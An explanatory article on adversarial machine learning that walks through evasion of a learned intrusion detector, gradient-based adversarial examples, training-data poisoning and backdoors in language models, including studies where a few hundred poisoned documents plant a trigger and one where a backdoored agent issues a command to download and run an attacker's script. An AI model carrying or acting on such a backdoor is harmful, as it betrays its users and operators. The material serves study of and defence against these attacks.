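# How learned components widen the attack surface of computer systems, and what securing them requires

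## What is a learned component, and what is an attack surface?

A learned component is a part of a program whose behaviour comes from fitting a mathematical model to data, rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote. Spam filters were an early example. Others now flag intrusions on computer networks, match faces to identity documents or help databases find records faster. Large language models read documents and operate other software on a user's behalf.

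Almost all learned components sit inside larger hand-written programs, which still have the usual weaknesses of such software. Fitting a component to data adds others: an attacker may tamper with the training data, craft an input that the model gets wrong, or use the model's answers to infer something its owner meant to keep private. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and of defences against them.

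### A written rule and a learned one for the same task

Snort is a free program, first developed in 1998, that inspects network traffic for attempts to break into computers. The network equipment company Cisco also sells it as part of a firewall. Since March 2024, Snort has included both hand-written and learned detectors, and both kinds can be used to detect an attack called SQL injection. Many websites store records in a database and build each query partly from text that a visitor typed. If a site does this carelessly, a visitor can type `1' OR 1=1--` where the site expects a number. The quotation mark ends the visitor's text early, the condition 1=1 is true for every record, and the two dashes make the database ignore whatever follows. The database may then return records the visitor isn't allowed to see.

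The older way to catch this is a signature, a rule in which an analyst specifies what to match. Cisco's guide to Snort rules includes a practice rule that raises an alert when the word "malicious" appears near the start of a web address sent to a server. The rule is a few lines long, and anyone who reads it can tell which requests will trigger it. Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML White Paper* (2024) explains that analysts fit real signatures tightly to a known exploit so that legitimate traffic seldom matches, so even a modest variation on the exploit may get through.

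Stultz (2024) announced SnortML, the learned alternative, in *Talos launching new machine learning-based exploit detection engine*. Engineers collect examples, and a training procedure finds the pattern. Snort's rule-writing guide includes a toy version built from two examples: the harmless query `foo=1`, with the label 0, and an injection like the one above, with the label 1. A label is the right answer attached to an example. The features are the numbers that represent an input to the model, here the values of up to 1,024 bytes of text. The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and the toy has 11,345 of them.

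Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK* (the title is short for "systematisation of knowledge"), write such a model as a function $h_\theta(x)$, where $x$ stands for the features and $\theta$ for the parameters. Training searches for the parameters that make the average error on the $n$ examples small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of example $i$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from that label. In the toy detector, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. It started at 0.691, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%, the same as a coin flip. After 100 passes over the two examples, it had fallen to 0.021, or roughly 98%.

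Using the finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed, and the model computes an output for inputs that were not in the training data. When the toy model received `foo=1' OR 2=2--`, which neither example contained, it returned a probability of 0.97 and Snort raised an alert. Nobody had written a rule for that string, and it is hard to read one out of the model's 11,345 parameters. Stack Overflow's *When the Sensor Starts Thinking* (2026) criticizes SnortML alerts for giving the score and the suspicious text without showing which bytes raised the score.

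The production model was trained on far more data and did well in Cisco's own tests. It missed one of 540 attack queries from a commercial traffic generator. On 9.8 million queries from a public archive of web pages, it raised only 463 alerts, of which 243 were false. But none of that traffic came from someone trying to fool SnortML in particular, and Stack Overflow knew of no published test with such traffic as of May 2026.

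### Attack surface, threat model and security goals

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as all the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. The definition is older than concerns about learned components and applies to any software.

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and calling a system secure means little without one. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one attacker works inside the company and can open the intrusion detector's model, while another can only eavesdrop on network traffic. The attack surface is the same for both, but the insider is strictly stronger, and a defence that stops the eavesdropper may do nothing against the insider.

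An attacker with white-box access can see the model's internals, such as its parameters, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read the answers. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has some inside information. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that NIST published in March 2025, reserve the term for full knowledge and call everything in between gray-box. Testers often assume white-box access to see the worst case, but real attackers may have it too. Companies ship models to phones, where a patient owner can take them apart, and a detector that runs on customers' own firewalls is plausibly in the same position.

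Security engineers traditionally sort an attacker's aims by the property they damage:

- Confidentiality: the model and its training data stay secret from people who should not have them.
- Integrity: nobody can make the system produce an output of their own choosing. For an intrusion detector, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, count an attack on integrity as one that gets an intrusion classified as normal.
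- Availability: the system stays usable. A detector that produces enough errors loses availability even while it is running, because administrators will switch it off.

Vassilev and colleagues use the word "privacy" where older writing uses "confidentiality". Their taxonomy also provides the standard names for the main attacks on learned components. Evasion is changing an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. Poisoning is interfering with training, most often by inserting or altering training data. Leakage, which they call privacy compromise, is the disclosure of restricted information, such as whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Model extraction is obtaining a model's design or parameters, typically by querying it.

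### One detector, from input to response

Papernot and colleagues divide the operation of a trained model into four stages, which are collecting the input, processing it into features, running the model, and acting on the output. Training data arrives by a separate path. One of their examples is a network intrusion detector, and SnortML fits the scheme closely.

Collection is open to strangers by design, because anyone who can reach the protected website can send it a request that the detector has to accept. A sender can also undermine integrity by delivering an exploit through a route that the model does not cover. SnortML scores only web requests, and Cisco's *SnortML* documentation notes that the firewall must first decrypt any encrypted ones. A sender who floods the detector with requests threatens availability.

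Hand-written code then extracts the query from the request and, according to Stack Overflow, cuts off anything beyond 1,024 bytes. The sender controls the request's length and encoding, and can look for cases where the detector and the web server end up with different text. This is again a threat to integrity, but it is hardly new, since a hand-written rule that relied on faulty parsing code would have the same problem.

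An outsider can attack the model itself by trying one version of an exploit after another, varying the encoding or the spacing, until the score drops below the alert threshold. This is called evasion, and it damages integrity. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that when many organisations run the same detector, an attacker with a copy can test exploits in private. An attacker who gathers enough of the model's answers may also be able to imitate it, which damages confidentiality. An employee or supplier with write access to the model file can change the detector's behaviour directly. The model's computing time can affect availability. One classification takes about 350 microseconds on the processor that Cisco tested, and the whole time budget for a packet is somewhere between the low hundreds of microseconds and a few milliseconds, according to Stack Overflow.

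The last stage turns a number into an alert or a block. In the version that Papernot and colleagues describe, the system filters future traffic from the sender's address. Someone who shares that address, in an office for example, could set off the detector on purpose and get everyone cut off, which is an attack on availability. A visible refusal also reveals how the detector classified the request, and Barreno and colleagues describe how an attacker could use such refusals to map what the detector allows.

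Training data reaches the models by a separate route. Talos, Cisco's security research group, trains the models on collections of malicious and benign traffic, then sends the trained models to customers through an update channel. Anyone whose traffic ends up in those collections, anyone who assigns the labels, and anyone who gains control of the channel could interfere. Attacks mislabelled as benign would train the model to let similar ones pass (integrity), and benign traffic mislabelled as malicious would train it to raise false alarms (availability). Confidentiality is also at risk if the collections contain real people's requests, because a trained model can reveal something about its training data.

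Most deployments do not yet train on what they detect. Stack Overflow argues that they should, but concedes that an attacker could then plant false examples by staging activity that automated analysis wrongly confirms as an attack. Barreno and colleagues had the same concern about any detector that keeps learning while in use, because the attacker gets a chance to influence each change, and gradual influence may be hard to notice.

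Setting the two kinds of detector side by side shows which entry points learning adds.

| Point of entry | Written rule | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Code that parses the traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Alerting and blocking | Yes | Yes |
| Update channel | Yes, for rules | Yes, for models |
| Training examples | No | Yes |
| Labels on those examples | No | Yes |
| Software library that runs the model | No | Yes |
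| Retraining on live traffic | No | Only if the operator sets it up |

Learning adds three entry points here, and a fourth if the operator retrains the model on data from its use. Herpig's *Attack Surface of Machine Learning* gives a broadly similar account, in which the conventional routes of attack remain and the design of machine learning adds others.

More entry points do not by themselves make a network less safe. Snort runs the rules and the model in parallel, and either can raise an alert alone, so fooling the model cannot hide an exploit that a rule would have caught. The model can still add false alarms, computing load, a possible leak of training data and any bugs in its supporting library. An operator who dropped the rules would be in a much weaker position, because attackers could then get exploits through by evading or poisoning the model.

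### How the field began

The theory came before most of the practice. In 1988 Michael Kearns and Ming Li analysed learning from examples that an adversary had partly corrupted. As Papernot and colleagues restate the result, no learning method can guarantee an error rate of $\epsilon$ if the adversary controls more than a fraction $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ of the examples, which is about 9% for a method that must be right nine times in ten. (Vassilev and colleagues list this work under evasion, but by their own definitions it is about poisoning.)

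Spam filtering made this a practical problem. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that spammers were already beating learned filters by adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. They modelled the contest as a game in which each change has a downside for the spammer, who disguises a message only when the benefit of getting it through outweighs the downsides. They assumed that the spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and worked out how an attacker could reverse-engineer enough of a filter to defeat it.

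In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks by whether they alter training, how narrow their target is, and whether they damage integrity or availability. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a real spam filter, useless. Papernot and colleagues' 2016 systematisation added confidentiality and privacy to the list of attackers' goals. It also covered the whole data pipeline, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at the algorithm in isolation. For their 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers in the field posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. They also gave generative models a separate branch, which includes prompt injection, the planting of text that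 a language model reads and then follows as an instruction.

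## Why does learning from data create weaknesses that written code lacks?

A learned detector has extra entry points because of how it is trained. Training makes a model good on average over inputs that resemble its examples, but an attacker can send other inputs. Training also carries information from the examples into the model and gives whoever supplies the examples some influence over what the program does. Engineers have no written description of correct behaviour to check the result against. Some of these faults are older than machine learning, and hash tables and processor caches have had them for decades.

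### Average error and chosen inputs

The standard theory of learning assumes that every input $x$, together with its right answer $y$, comes from one fixed but unknown probability distribution $D$. A developer would like to minimise the expected risk of a model $h$, which is its average loss over that whole distribution:

$$r(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(h(x),\, y)\big]$$

Nobody knows $D$, so training instead minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss on a set of examples drawn from $D$.

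The "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee justifies the substitution. Let $h^*$ be the best function that the chosen type of model can represent, and $\hat{h}$ the one that training found. In the form that Papernot and colleagues gave in 2016, the guarantee is

$$P\big(|r(h^*) - r(\hat{h})| \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, for example, there is at least a 95% chance of drawing a training set that yields a model within 0.01 of the best available. This guarantee requires enough examples for the empirical risk to stay close to the expected risk for every candidate function at once, and a training procedure that gets close to the minimum empirical risk.

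All of this concerns $r$, an average over $D$. An attacker who picks the inputs replaces $D$ with another distribution, and the guarantee no longer applies. Even when inputs come from $D$, rare ones barely affect the average. An input with a probability of one in a billion adds at most a billionth to the error rate, but an attacker who finds that input can send it every time. Papernot and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model scores 100% and still gets many inputs wrong, because those inputs have probability zero under $D$.

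Often the attacker doesn't need an unusual input. Suppose a model errs on 0.1% of inputs, and an attacker can try 10,000 independent ones. The chance that the model handles all of them correctly is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.000045, so the attacker has a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one error. The attacker needs about 693 tries for an even chance. If the error rate were a hundred times lower, that would rise to about 69,300 tries, which is still not many for an automated attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls this the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs and hopes for a mistake.

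The arithmetic simplifies a real attack. The attacker needs the detector to miss an exploit, so false alarms don't help. In Cisco's test, SnortML missed one attack query in 540. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of getting at least one query through in 374 tries, if each were an independent draw from similar traffic. Variants of a single exploit are not independent and may all fail together. However, an attacker who learns from each blocked attempt should do better than one who guesses blindly.

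Standard classifiers also have no way to decline an input. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a medical insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, or low risk. Given the records of a patient who is merely nearsighted, the model still has to choose one of the three. Papernot points out that this would happen even if the model had learned its training distribution perfectly.

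### Information flows from the training data to the output

A programmer can write a sorting routine without any customer data, so the finished code contains nothing about the customers. A trained model's output depends on its parameters, which depend on the training examples, so information can flow from each example to every answer the model gives. *Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou et al., 2022) identifies these added information flows and the loss of worst-case guarantees as the two root causes of weakness in software that contains models.

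The path from data to behaviour matters most when several people share a model. A database may control which records each user can read, but if one model learns from everyone's activity and serves everyone, its behaviour can reveal one user's information to another. Schuster and colleagues regard some of this leakage as inherent, because the reason for using a model is that it adapts to the data it observes.

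A model can leak its training data only if its outputs depend on that data, but how much it leaks may not depend mainly on the strength of that dependence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) disputes the usual explanation that a family of privacy defences works by weakening this dependence. In its experiments, the better such a defence protected the training data, the more vulnerable the model tended to be to adversarial examples. The paper attributes the protection to the model's reliance on fragile features of the input. If that is right, protecting training data this way makes evasion easier.

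### There is no specification to check against

A sorting routine must output the same items it was given, in order. Because this specification is exact, a tester can check any result against it, and for a short routine a mathematician can prove that every result will meet it. For a spam filter, the nearest equivalent is "flag the spam". Papernot describes the informal requirement as solving the intended task, and only that task, on all valid inputs, and notes that nobody knows how to state this precisely. This is to be expected, since people turn to learning largely because they cannot write the rule down.

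Privacy is easier to specify. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a model's behaviour, gives engineers a definition that they can prove an algorithm meets. Integrity can be partly specified too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes between testing a model with many attacks and issuing a certificate, which is a proof that covers a stated range of changes to the input. A stronger attack can overturn the test results but not the certificate, though certificates are often conservative. Such a certificate also proves only that the model's answer is stable, and a model can give the same wrong answer about an image under every small change to it.

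Ordinary testing also reveals much less about a learned component. Testers of written code commonly measure line coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. If a line that handles negative numbers has never run, they know to test a negative number. But a neural network's logic is in its parameters, and almost every input passes through the same matrix multiplications. One harmless query to the toy SQL injection detector could run nearly every line of its code, yet testers would learn very little about how its 11,345 parameters process an attack.

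One substitute researchers have proposed counts how many of the network's neurons produce a value above some threshold during testing. Papernot objects that the logic may lie in complicated arrangements of many neurons, which such a count can miss. Another substitute compares the pattern of values across a whole layer to see how different each test is from earlier ones. Neither settles which inputs the tests should cover. The set of all images is easy to define by the range of values a pixel can take, but almost all of those images are noise, and nobody has defined the set of natural ones.

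### Whoever supplies data helps to write the program

Software companies usually restrict who can change their source code, and colleagues can review each change. Training examples also determine what the program does, but they may come from strangers. Papernot and colleagues note in the 2018 version of their systematisation that an attacker with unlimited power over the training data can make the learner produce any function. The interesting cases are therefore those where the attacker controls only part of the data.

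Polygraph was a tool that examined the traffic of worms, programs that spread themselves from computer to computer, and generated signatures for detecting them. Papernot and colleagues describe a 2006 attack in which Perdisci and others added noise to a worm's traffic so that Polygraph based its signatures on fragments unrelated to how the worm worked. The signatures looked like rules an analyst would write, but the worm's author had in effect chosen what went into them.

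Written software also has outside contributors, some of them malicious, but a programmer can read a proposed change to the code and work out at least roughly what it will do. The effect of a training example is harder to predict because it depends on all the other examples and on the training procedure. Papernot and colleagues observe that the available mathematical bounds are often too loose to measure the damage from malicious examples.

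### The "no free lunch" result

The 2016 version of the systematisation closes with a theorem that Papernot and colleagues call a "no free lunch" result. It concerns a fixed class $\mathcal{H}$ of functions that a model can represent, such as all linear classifiers, and it rests on three assumptions:

- The developer has enough data that the trained model is, for practical purposes, $h^*$, the best function in $\mathcal{H}$ for the ordinary distribution $D$.
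- An attacker is present with probability $q$.
- The attacker, when present, can replace $D$ with a distribution on which even the best function in $\mathcal{H}$ has an expected loss at least $\alpha_0$ higher than $h^*$ has on $D$.

Under these assumptions, every function in $\mathcal{H}$, and every random mixture of them, has an expected loss of at least

$$r(h^*) + q\,\alpha_0$$

Nothing in $\mathcal{H}$ has a loss below $r(h^*)$ without an attacker, or below $r(h^*) + \alpha_0$ with one. Weighting these two limits by $1-q$ and $q$ proves the bound. If the ordinary loss is 1%, the attack adds 20 percentage points and an attacker is present 10% of the time, the developer can't get the expected loss below 3%.

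A second theorem describes a possible defense. If moving to a richer class of functions lowers the minimum loss by at least $\beta$, some function in that class has a loss no greater than $r(h^*) + q\alpha_0 - \beta$. This defense also requires that the attacker keep using an attack designed for the simpler class, because the first theorem applies again if the attack is effective against the richer class. Richer classes also need more data, and most developers have a fixed amount.

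The theorem proves less than its name suggests. It assumes that an effective attack exists, and Papernot and colleagues leave open when one does. It also can't explain why learned code is weaker than written code, because the bound covers every function in the class, including one a programmer wrote by hand. And it doesn't prove that accuracy and resilience conflict. Papernot and colleagues call that a false dichotomy, because a classifier that is right about every possible input leaves an attacker nothing to exploit. Their 2018 published version omits the theorem.

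Later work has shown that accuracy and robustness conflict for some data distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes data with many features that are each only slightly informative. A classifier that averages them can be very accurate, but an attacker who can shift every feature a little can reverse the average. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore those features, which makes it less accurate.

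Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, conclude more hopefully that defending against small changes to inputs need not reduce accuracy much. They note that some earlier impossibility results covered only linear classifiers, and they study a two-class problem in which the classifier may be any region of space. If an attacker can move an input by at most $\epsilon$, the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a constant times $\epsilon$ of the ideal boundary when that boundary is smooth, and within a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ when it has corners.

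For a finite training set, the proof again requires an impractical amount of data. The number of examples it needs grows like $\epsilon^{-Cd}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. With $C = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and only ten features, that is $10^{20}$ examples, and even a small photograph has thousands of features.

In practice, image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples have been substantially less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of these robust models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the 30 robust models averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered images, 8.5 percentage points below ordinary models of the same design. Under attack they averaged 46.7%. Across the four settings tested, the average gap to ordinary models of the same or similar design ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points.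 These results cover only the methods people have tried, so they don't establish that the gap is unavoidable. But they do mean that a defended model is often an easier target for an attacker who alters nothing and waits for an ordinary mistake.

### Hash tables, caches and branch predictors

Programmers relied on average-case behaviour long before they trained models. A hash table, for example, stores records in numbered buckets, using a hash function to turn each record's key into a bucket number. If the keys scatter evenly, inserting $n$ records takes time proportional to $n$. If they all land in one bucket, the program searches the earlier records at each insertion, and the total time grows with $n^2$. For random keys and $b$ buckets, the probability of this is $(1/b)^{n-1}$, which is small enough to ignore.

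Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed that an attacker who picks the keys can make a hash table extremely slow. In about an hour of computation, they generated roughly 100,000 colliding strings for each of two versions of the programming language Perl. Inserting 90,000 strings took almost two hours in the version they were designed to attack, but less than two seconds when they were designed for the other version. They also attacked Bro, a network intrusion detector with a very simple hash function, and made it drop up to 71% of its traffic while sending data more slowly than a dial-up modem.

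This is the same mistake as trusting a low average error rate, though it involved no machine learning. But hash tables have a provable remedy that takes little computation. In universal hashing, which dates from 1979, the program picks its hash function at random from a suitable family and keeps the choice secret. Any two keys then have only a small chance of colliding, even if an attacker chose them. In one of Crosby and Wallach's tests, a universal hash function processed 33 megabytes a second, compared with 50 for the crudest alternative. Programmers were slow to adopt the remedy, and researchers demonstrated the attack again on web servers in 2011 (Holmes, 2019, *Efficiently Generating Python Hash Collisions*).

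Keeping a classifier's parameters secret protects it much less than secrecy protects a hash function. Papernot explains that an attacker can train a substitute model on the classifier's answers, and that inputs which fool the substitute often fool the original too. A theorem shows that a secret hash function is safe against every choice of keys, but no equivalent is known for classifiers.

Caches are closer to learned components, because they adapt to how memory is used. A processor's cache keeps recently used data, so when two programs share a cache, the time one takes to read memory can reveal what the other has been doing, even though the operating system is supposed to keep them apart. Osvik, Shamir and Tromer (2005), in *Cache attacks and countermeasures*, used these timings to recover the full key of an encrypted Linux disk partition after 800 writes, which took 65 milliseconds.

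When a program reaches an "if" whose condition depends on data that hasn't arrived yet, the processor's branch predictor guesses the outcome from past behaviour, and the processor carries on. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, exploited this in processors from Intel, AMD and ARM. Their attacker first calls the victim's code many times with a valid position in a list, which trains the predictor to guess that the code's bounds check will pass. The attacker then supplies a position outside the list. The predictor guesses that the check will pass, so the processor reads a secret byte from beyond the list and uses it to decide which part of a second list to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the loaded data stays in the cache. The attacker can then work out the byte by timing reads to find which part was loaded.

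Here the attacker has supplied the training data, and a shared component has carried information between programs that should be separate. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes the predictor's state as "poisoned", which an attacker can do from a different process. Schuster and colleagues conclude that caches and branch predictors are in effect old learned systems, and that their long record of timing attacks is no coincidence. If so, they are evidence that adapting to other people's data is risky even in components that aren't called machine learning.

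Schuster and colleagues expect this kind of adaptation, once confined to a few well-known shared parts, to spread through much more software. Models can also retain the influence of old data longer than caches do, because newer data displaces cache entries, while a model's parameters keep the influence of their training data until someone replaces or retrains the model.

The missing specification is the larger difference. A hash table under attack is slow but still returns the right record, and the same is true of a database index that uses a model only to find records faster. A processor eventually checks whether its prediction about a branch was correct, and Spectre exploits the traces that remain after it corrects a wrong one. An intrusion detector's decision about a request is also a prediction, but the detector has no later step that determines the right answer and corrects a wrong decision.

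## How can an attacker change what a learned component does?

An attacker can alter the input that a learned component receives, which is called evasion, or the data that it learns from, which is called poisoning. Evasion leaves the model unchanged, so the attacker usually has to repeat the work for each new input, whereas poisoning changes the model for everyone who uses it.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

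Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the loss small. Evasion keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to make the loss large, within a limit on how much the input may change. For an input $x$ with the right answer $y$, the attacker looks for the change $\eta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(h_\theta(x+\eta),\, y\big)$$

The condition under the "max" means that no feature may change by more than $\epsilon$. If the features are pixels and $\epsilon$ is small enough, a person can't tell the changed image from the original.

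An exact solution is hard to find for a deep network, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap approximation called the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. The attacker keeps only the signs, raising each feature with a positive gradient by $\epsilon$ and lowering each feature with a negative one by the same amount:

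$$\eta = \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(h_\theta(x),\, y)\big)$$

A linear classifier shows why such small changes can work. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score $s$, which it converts to a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose a detector gives an attack a score of 3, or a probability of 95%. Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker may change each feature by 0.01. Lowering the features with positive weights and raising the others takes 0.001 off the score per feature. The result depends on how many features there are:

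| Number of features | Fall in score, chosen changes | Probability afterwards | Typical shift, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 94.8% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.09% | 0.1 |

In general the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of features and $m$ is the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their effect grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. This is how a classifier can cope well with noisy images and still fail on a computed change that is no larger than the noise. (The table assumes that the weights stay the same size as features are added. Smaller weights would make the detector harder to move.)

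Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They let each pixel change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which is visible but leaves the digits readable. Photographs have many more pixels and need much smaller changes. A change about the size of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image made GoogLeNet, a deep network, misclassify a photograph.

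The gradient sign gives the best possible attack on the linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same explanation to hold, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this. The networks it tested divide the space of inputs into regions and compute a different linear function in each. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The method works on deep networks, but probably not because they behave linearly.

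If the gradient changes along the way, it makes sense to recompute it. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard attack for evaluating defences:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x}\, \ell(h_\theta(x^t),\, y))\big)$$

After each step, $\Pi$ moves any feature that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. Newer image models are still vulnerable, and even the robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's 2026 comparison often failed under attack.

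### Attacking through a copy

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, which most attackers don't have. They can instead compute adversarial examples on a substitute model trained on the target's outputs, as Papernot described. This works because inputs that fool one model tend to fool others trained for the same task, a property called transfer.

The linear example suggests why an attack can work even if the substitute is only a rough copy of the target. Suppose the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for only 70% of the 10,000 features. The attacker's changes lower the target's score by 7 through those features and raise it by 3 through the rest, so the score falls from 3 to −1 and the probability from 95% to 27%.

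Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples computed on one network also fool another. They used two networks that read handwritten digits, one ordinary and one trained to resist adversarial examples. Both misread about 1% of unaltered digits. With full access to the ordinary network, their single-step attack raised its error rate to 89.4%. Examples computed on the resistant network raised the ordinary network's error rate to 40.9%, and examples computed on the ordinary network raised the resistant network's to 19.6%.

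That setting favored the attacker because both networks had learned from the same collection of digits and had similar designs. Someone attacking a commercial product has to guess the training data and the design, and the operator may notice the queries used to build the copy.

### Physical objects and working files

Vassilev and colleagues list well-known cases from computer vision. Altered inputs have made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, classifiers misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs, and systems in high-security settings misidentify people wearing glasses.

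An attacker who puts stickers on a road sign can't control the exact image a car's camera records, because that also depends on distance, angle and light. The stickers therefore have to work across many views, and the change usually has to be bigger than one made directly to an image file. The attacker doesn't need access to the car's software while the car is driving, but does need the car's vision model, or something like it, to design the stickers.

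An attacker who alters malware or network traffic faces different limits from one who alters an image. A pixel's value can be raised by 1%, but a byte in a program can only be replaced with a different byte, and the wrong replacement stops the program from running. To get an SQL injection past a learned detector, an attacker has to find another query that the database will still execute. But the change need not be small, because often no person inspects the input. An attacker can add thousands of bytes of harmless padding to a file if the program still runs. An error rate measured with a limit of $\epsilon$ per pixel is therefore weak evidence of how well a malware detector would withstand attack.

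### Degrading a model and planting a backdoor

A poisoner may want a model to become worse at everything, or to behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. The second kind of hidden behaviour is a backdoor. (There is also targeted poisoning, which aims to make the model wrong about one chosen input.)

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general degradation in language models. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text, and compared models trained on partly corrupted text with otherwise identical clean ones. If $p$ is the poisoned share of the training text, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

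$$\Delta(p) \approx C\,p^{\,a}$$

with an exponent $a$ that was not a whole number and that changed with the model's size and over the course of training.

This was unexpected, because a simple argument gives $a = 2$. A little poison moves the trained parameters by an amount proportional to $p$. The clean model minimizes the loss, so the slope there is zero and a small move of size $p$ raises the loss by only about $p^2$. Halder and colleagues prove this for any sufficiently smooth problem, then construct a regression problem in which it fails. The data in that problem contain rare, extreme values, and training caps their influence. Lowering the cap limits the poison's influence but also discards useful information.

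In this regression problem, the damage is proportional to the amount of poison raised to an exponent. If $q$ describes how quickly extreme values become rare, the exponent is $q/(q+2)$ when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, and $2-2/q$ when examples are far more plentiful. With $q = 3$, these are 0.6 and 1.33. A developer who removed 99% of the poison from a dataset would cut the damage by a factor of 10,000 if the exponent were 2, but by only about 16 if it were 0.6. It is still a hypothesis that language models resemble this regression problem.

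Halder and colleagues poisoned larger shares of their data than studies of backdoors do. A developer is also likely to notice when a model gets worse at everything, but a backdoor can leave ordinary test results unchanged because the tests don't contain the trigger.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

Until recently, most studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make large models hard to poison, since even 0.1% of a huge collection is a great deal of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than the percentage. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million,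 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the rest on half or twice as many.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a fixed trigger string. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. No attack with 100 documents succeeded, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already meant noticeably broken text.

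A likely reason is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text. Adding clean documents lowers the proportion of poisoned ones but doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger differently. Souly and colleagues got similar results with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They also poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model further on a smaller set of examples. This attack aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

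*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that an attack's success can depend on the clean training examples as well as the number of poisoned ones. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to answer in German when a prompt began with the user name Michael. Poisoned examples alone barely worked, and even twenty times as many produced German in at most 4.0% of responses. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German responses peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were. Presumably the model needs clean examples for contrast to learn that the name matters. If so, clean data can help the attacker, and a developer who tests suspicious examples by themselves may wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

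Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. Souly and colleagues left open whether a more complex behaviour would take more documents, and a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), suggests that it does. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models that turn a user's requests into computer commands. Their backdoor made the model issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker could change the script at any time without touching the model.

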